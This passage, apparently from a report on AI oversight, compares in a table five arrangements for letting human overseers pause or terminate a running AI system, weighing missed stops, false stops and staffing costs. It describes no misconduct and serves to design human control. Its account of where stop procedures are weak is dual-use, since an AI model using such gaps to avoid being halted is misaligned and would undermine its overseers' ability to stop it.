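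### Comparing the five arrangements

Nobody has tested the five arrangements against one another, so the table gives a judgement about the likely effects of each. A company could combine several of them.

| Arrangement | Effect on missed stops | Effect on false stops | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination with no questions asked | Fewer when the overseer is fairly sure; little change when she has only a mild suspicion | Probably more, and each one is expensive | Abandoned tasks, incomplete evaluations and longer waits for customers |
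| Free pause, with a second person needed to terminate | Fewer, including some that begin with a weak suspicion | More needless pauses, but fewer needless terminations | Someone qualified who can respond quickly at any hour |
| Free withdrawal, with relief ready | Fewer if the first overseer is tired or distressed and her replacement can recognise the problem | Probably fewer, because an upset overseer can leave without halting the system | Spare staff and time for handovers |
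| Free stop, followed by a blame-free review | Fewer if overseers trust the review; more if it feels like a penalty | Fewer over time, as overseers learn which warning signs are harmless | Staff time, including time to review decisions to continue |
| Compulsory breaks, rotation and automated stops | Fewer, including some that the overseer would never have noticed; the evidence for rotation is weak | Little known effect from breaks or rotation; automated stops add false alarms of their own | Lost working time, monitoring software and more surveillance if the company plants errors |
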